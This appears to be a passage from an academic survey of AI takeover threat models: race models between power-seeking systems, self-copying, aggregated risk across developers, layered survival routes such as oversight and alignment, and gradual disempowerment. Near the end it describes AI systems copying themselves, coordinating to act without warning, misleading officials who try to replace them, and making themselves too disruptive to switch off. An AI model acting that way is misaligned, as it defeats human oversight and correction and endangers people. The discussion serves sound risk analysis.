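A system with a long enough lead might win before anyone else was ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, model this as a race between the first two AI systems with general intelligence and a tendency to seek power. Each needs the same time after its creation to get free and become able to act. The first then prepares an attack that would permanently disempower any rival without a defence, while the second, which started later, prepares its defence. Since the time that both need to get going cancels out, the first system wins if

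attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 3. If the second system is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. If it is 60 days behind and the attack takes only 6 days, the first system wins easily. The condition favours the attacker, because a defender that works equally fast still starts later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider someone who is confident that the lag will be months and that attack and defence will take days. The probabilities they assign to this person imply at least a 92% chance that one system ends up alone.

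Attack may also be easier than defence. If a network has 100 equally findable weaknesses, and the attacker finds one while the defender finds and repairs one, the attack has only a 1% chance of failing, because both sides would have to find the same weakness. But if the defender invests enough to repair 99 of them, an attacker that finds one at random has only a 1% chance of getting in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect cyberattack to have the advantage when both sides invest little, but not necessarily when they invest a lot.

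The race model is less informative about a contest with humanity, because it includes no people and its defender begins to prepare only after coming into existence. People could use weaker AI to help secure networks and factories years before the first such system appeared. A 60-day lead would then matter much less, provided they had correctly guessed what they would need to defend against.

The number of developers affects "some" and "enough" in opposite ways. With more developers, at least one is more likely to build a power-seeking system. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that more projects would shorten the lag between one system and the next, which makes it harder for any single system to get far ahead.

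A few power-seeking systems may become many by copying themselves. A system that doubled its number of copies every day would have more than 1,000 after ten days. It would need computers to run them, so its growth would depend on how well it could hack, buy or rent other people's machines.

Bales allows that several AI systems, each better than humans in a different domain, could cooperate to seize power that none could take alone. Whether they would do so depends partly on whether they could make and keep agreements with one another better than with people, and on whether people had something to offer them. But AI systems could also leave people powerless without forming a single bloc, even while competing fiercely among themselves. Carlsmith points out that no one person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans.

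#### Risks that add up across developers

The chance of catastrophe can build up across many decisions that each carry a small risk. Suppose a company expects $200 million in profit from releasing a system that has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, five times the profit. But if the company can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth, its own expected loss is only $5 million, so it has a financial reason to go ahead. If 500 companies made the same choice and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5%.

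The harm from many systems can add up, as well as the risk. If 1,000 systems each took control of 0.06% of the world's electricity supply, none would look like a threat to humanity, but together they would hold 60%. Carlsmith thinks the power-seeking of many uncoordinated systems could add up to catastrophe in this way. This route requires many systems that each seek a little power, so power-seeking has to be closer to "typical" than it does for the other routes.

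Carlsmith also warns that developers who spend less on alignment may improve their systems' abilities faster. The least careful developers could then own the most powerful systems, and the strength of a few systems would matter more than their number. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because responsible developers may also have more money and talent. Drug companies also compete hard, but regulation and legal liability have helped keep them from abandoning safety. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, which gives other manufacturers a strong reason for caution. But liability works less well when the possible damage far exceeds what a company could pay.

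### How other systems could hold them back

A power-seeking minority would face people and whatever AI systems they could rely on. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, provide a useful way to locate this possibility. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

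- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Those who rely on strict alignment to prevent disaster must argue that no system will seek power, because a single exception might be enough to cause one. Those who rely on oversight can accept that some systems will seek power, but must argue that too few will get the chance to use it to cause a disaster.

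Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could last, because safeguards would have to become more reliable as systems became more powerful. They consider a period of a few thousand years, over which small risks add up as they do across independent systems. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure would be 63% over 1,000 years and 95% over 3,000. A society could do better by improving its safeguards, but the yearly risk would have to keep falling.

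To estimate the overall danger, they multiply the chances that each way of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these chances were 50%, the probability of destruction would be about 6%. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no view about how likely each layer of safety is to fail should raise their estimate of the danger because of the structural relationships between the layers. For instance, alignment and oversight might both fail because developers could not tell what goals their systems had. Two independent layers that each had a 50% chance of failing would fail together 25% of the time, but if the failure of one guaranteed the failure of the other, the figure would be 50%. The method allows for this correlation as long as people assume that the earlier layers have failed when they estimate the chance that a later one will.

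#### Systems that block one another

In a reply, Dung describes a way of surviving that does not fit the list well. Many superhuman systems might exist, with some out of human control and many or even all of them misaligned, yet any system that tried to take over might fail because the others would stop it. Dung compares this to the human case, in which no individual can destroy humanity and large groups that wanted to would find it hard to coordinate. If this is right, catastrophe may not follow even if power-seeking is typical of such systems.

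Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the addition as a fifth way of surviving, though they mostly have in mind aligned systems that restrain misaligned ones. They link it to scalable oversight, a research programme in which weaker AI systems help people check stronger ones, in the hope that each generation of trusted systems can test the next. But every check would have to work. If each had a 95% chance of working, ten in a row would all work only about 60% of the time.

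They also argue that many systems are safer than one. In the earlier draft, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each superintelligent system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If a single system ends up in charge, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are a great many systems, about 10% of them will be aligned. Cappelen and colleagues reason that if the systems bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones should get about 10% of all resources, enough for humanity to survive. Anyone averse to risk would prefer a guaranteed 10% of resources to a 10% chance of getting them all. For example, if value rose with the square root of one's share, the guaranteed 10% would be worth 0.32 and the gamble 0.10.

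Cappelen and colleagues list three complications. The systems might fight, misaligned systems might find it easy to destroy humanity despite the opposition, and aligned systems might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their abilities. If each aligned system had half the bargaining power of a misaligned one, humanity's share would fall from 10% to about 5%. They conclude that it is hard to say whether one system or many would be safer.

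A more basic problem is that the argument assumes the systems are independent. With many independent systems, the share that is aligned will be close to 10%. But if they are all copies of one model, or share a decisive flaw in their training, there is a 10% chance that all are aligned and a 90% chance that none is. Humanity then faces the same risk as with a single system. For the same reason, a model is poorly suited to monitoring copies of itself. Relying on AI systems to check one another therefore requires systems that differ in the relevant motives, not just a large number of them.

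Rivalry among misaligned systems could stop any one of them from taking complete control, but people might still end up with none. Whether that counts as survival depends on the definition. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not the loss of political control alone. By their definition, humanity would survive in a world where AI systems governed but left people free in their private lives, though Bales might call this disenfranchisement.

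Defenders also gain time to correct the problem if power-seeking systems arise independently, because the first ones will probably act alone and fail. Copies that share a goal could instead wait until they were all in place and act together, with no earlier failure to warn anyone.

Svarc thinks serious conflict need not end in destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and seldom try to destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires some parity of strength, and that humanity may be unable to deter systems vastly more powerful than itself. They add that, over thousands of years, countries do pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. Their reply is strong if a few systems get far ahead of everyone else, but much weaker if people and the AI systems on their side keep pace.

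### If no AI system seeks power

In all these cases, at least one AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence even if none did. In their gradual disempowerment scenario, AI systems replace people in one role after another, without a sudden technical breakthrough or any openly hostile system.

The loss would spread through several parts of society at once. In the economy, AI would take over people's work and then decisions about what to produce. In culture, AI-generated material would shape what people believe and value. In politics, officials might rely on an efficient AI bureaucracy that depended little on voters. Each step could look sensible to the people taking it. For example, a company whose rivals had replaced their managers with cheaper AI systems might have to do the same or close. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions could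 slowly stop serving human interests this way, until people could no longer reverse the process.

If the argument for gradual disempowerment is right, the power-seeking premise is not necessary for human disempowerment, and even proof that no AI system would ever seek power would rule out only some of the routes to it. This does not refute the power-seeking argument, which needs only one route to work. Takeover still requires at least one AI system to seek power. Gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to want power themselves, but it may still involve the pursuit of power, because the companies and governments that adopt AI are often after profit or advantage.

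The two routes could also combine. If AI systems already ran most factories, payments and government offices, a few that did seek power would have less left to seize and fewer people able to resist them. Gradual change could therefore lower the number of power-seeking systems that counts as "enough".

Slow losses are also harder to guard against. Vredenburgh, in another reply to *AI Survival Stories*, raises this difficulty for the precautionary principle, under which governments should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If the danger builds up slowly, no single year of AI development may look dangerous enough to stop. Cappelen and colleagues answer that, in theory, the risk must cross the principle's threshold at some point, and that each year's decision should also account for how much harder it makes stopping later. They agree this would be difficult in practice.

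#### Would people let it happen?

The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, people who lose their jobs also lose influence, which makes further losses easier. But job losses might also lead to strikes, new parties, regulation or sabotage, any of which could slow or reverse the process. In Jedlička's view, the scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to new technology.

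People may also react before the losses occur. In Jedlička's example, customers who believe their bank is about to fail withdraw their money and bring it down, even if the bank was sound. Likewise, a widespread expectation that AI will take away people's influence could produce political conflict well before AI can do so. Jedlička calls such a break in social life, caused by the anticipation of advanced AI, a "social singularity".

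The objection gives good reason to doubt a smooth and unopposed decline, but less reason to think that people would win. In their exchange with other critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of unrest over automation that led to a permanent ban in any field. The Luddites fought textile machinery in England and failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, but that is a small exception. A ban in one region might also achieve little, because the places that kept developing AI would grow faster. But people would not need a permanent ban to keep their influence. They might tax AI companies, reserve certain decisions for humans or slow the change enough to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues say that preventing the decline will take substantial effort, including regulation and international coordination, but they do not call it inevitable.

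Resistance would also depend on whether people could still change or remove the AI systems they relied on. If some of those systems misled the officials who tried to replace them, or made themselves too disruptive to switch off, an unplanned decline in human influence could become permanent. Power-seeking by a few systems might then determine whether people could recover influence they had lost for other reasons.
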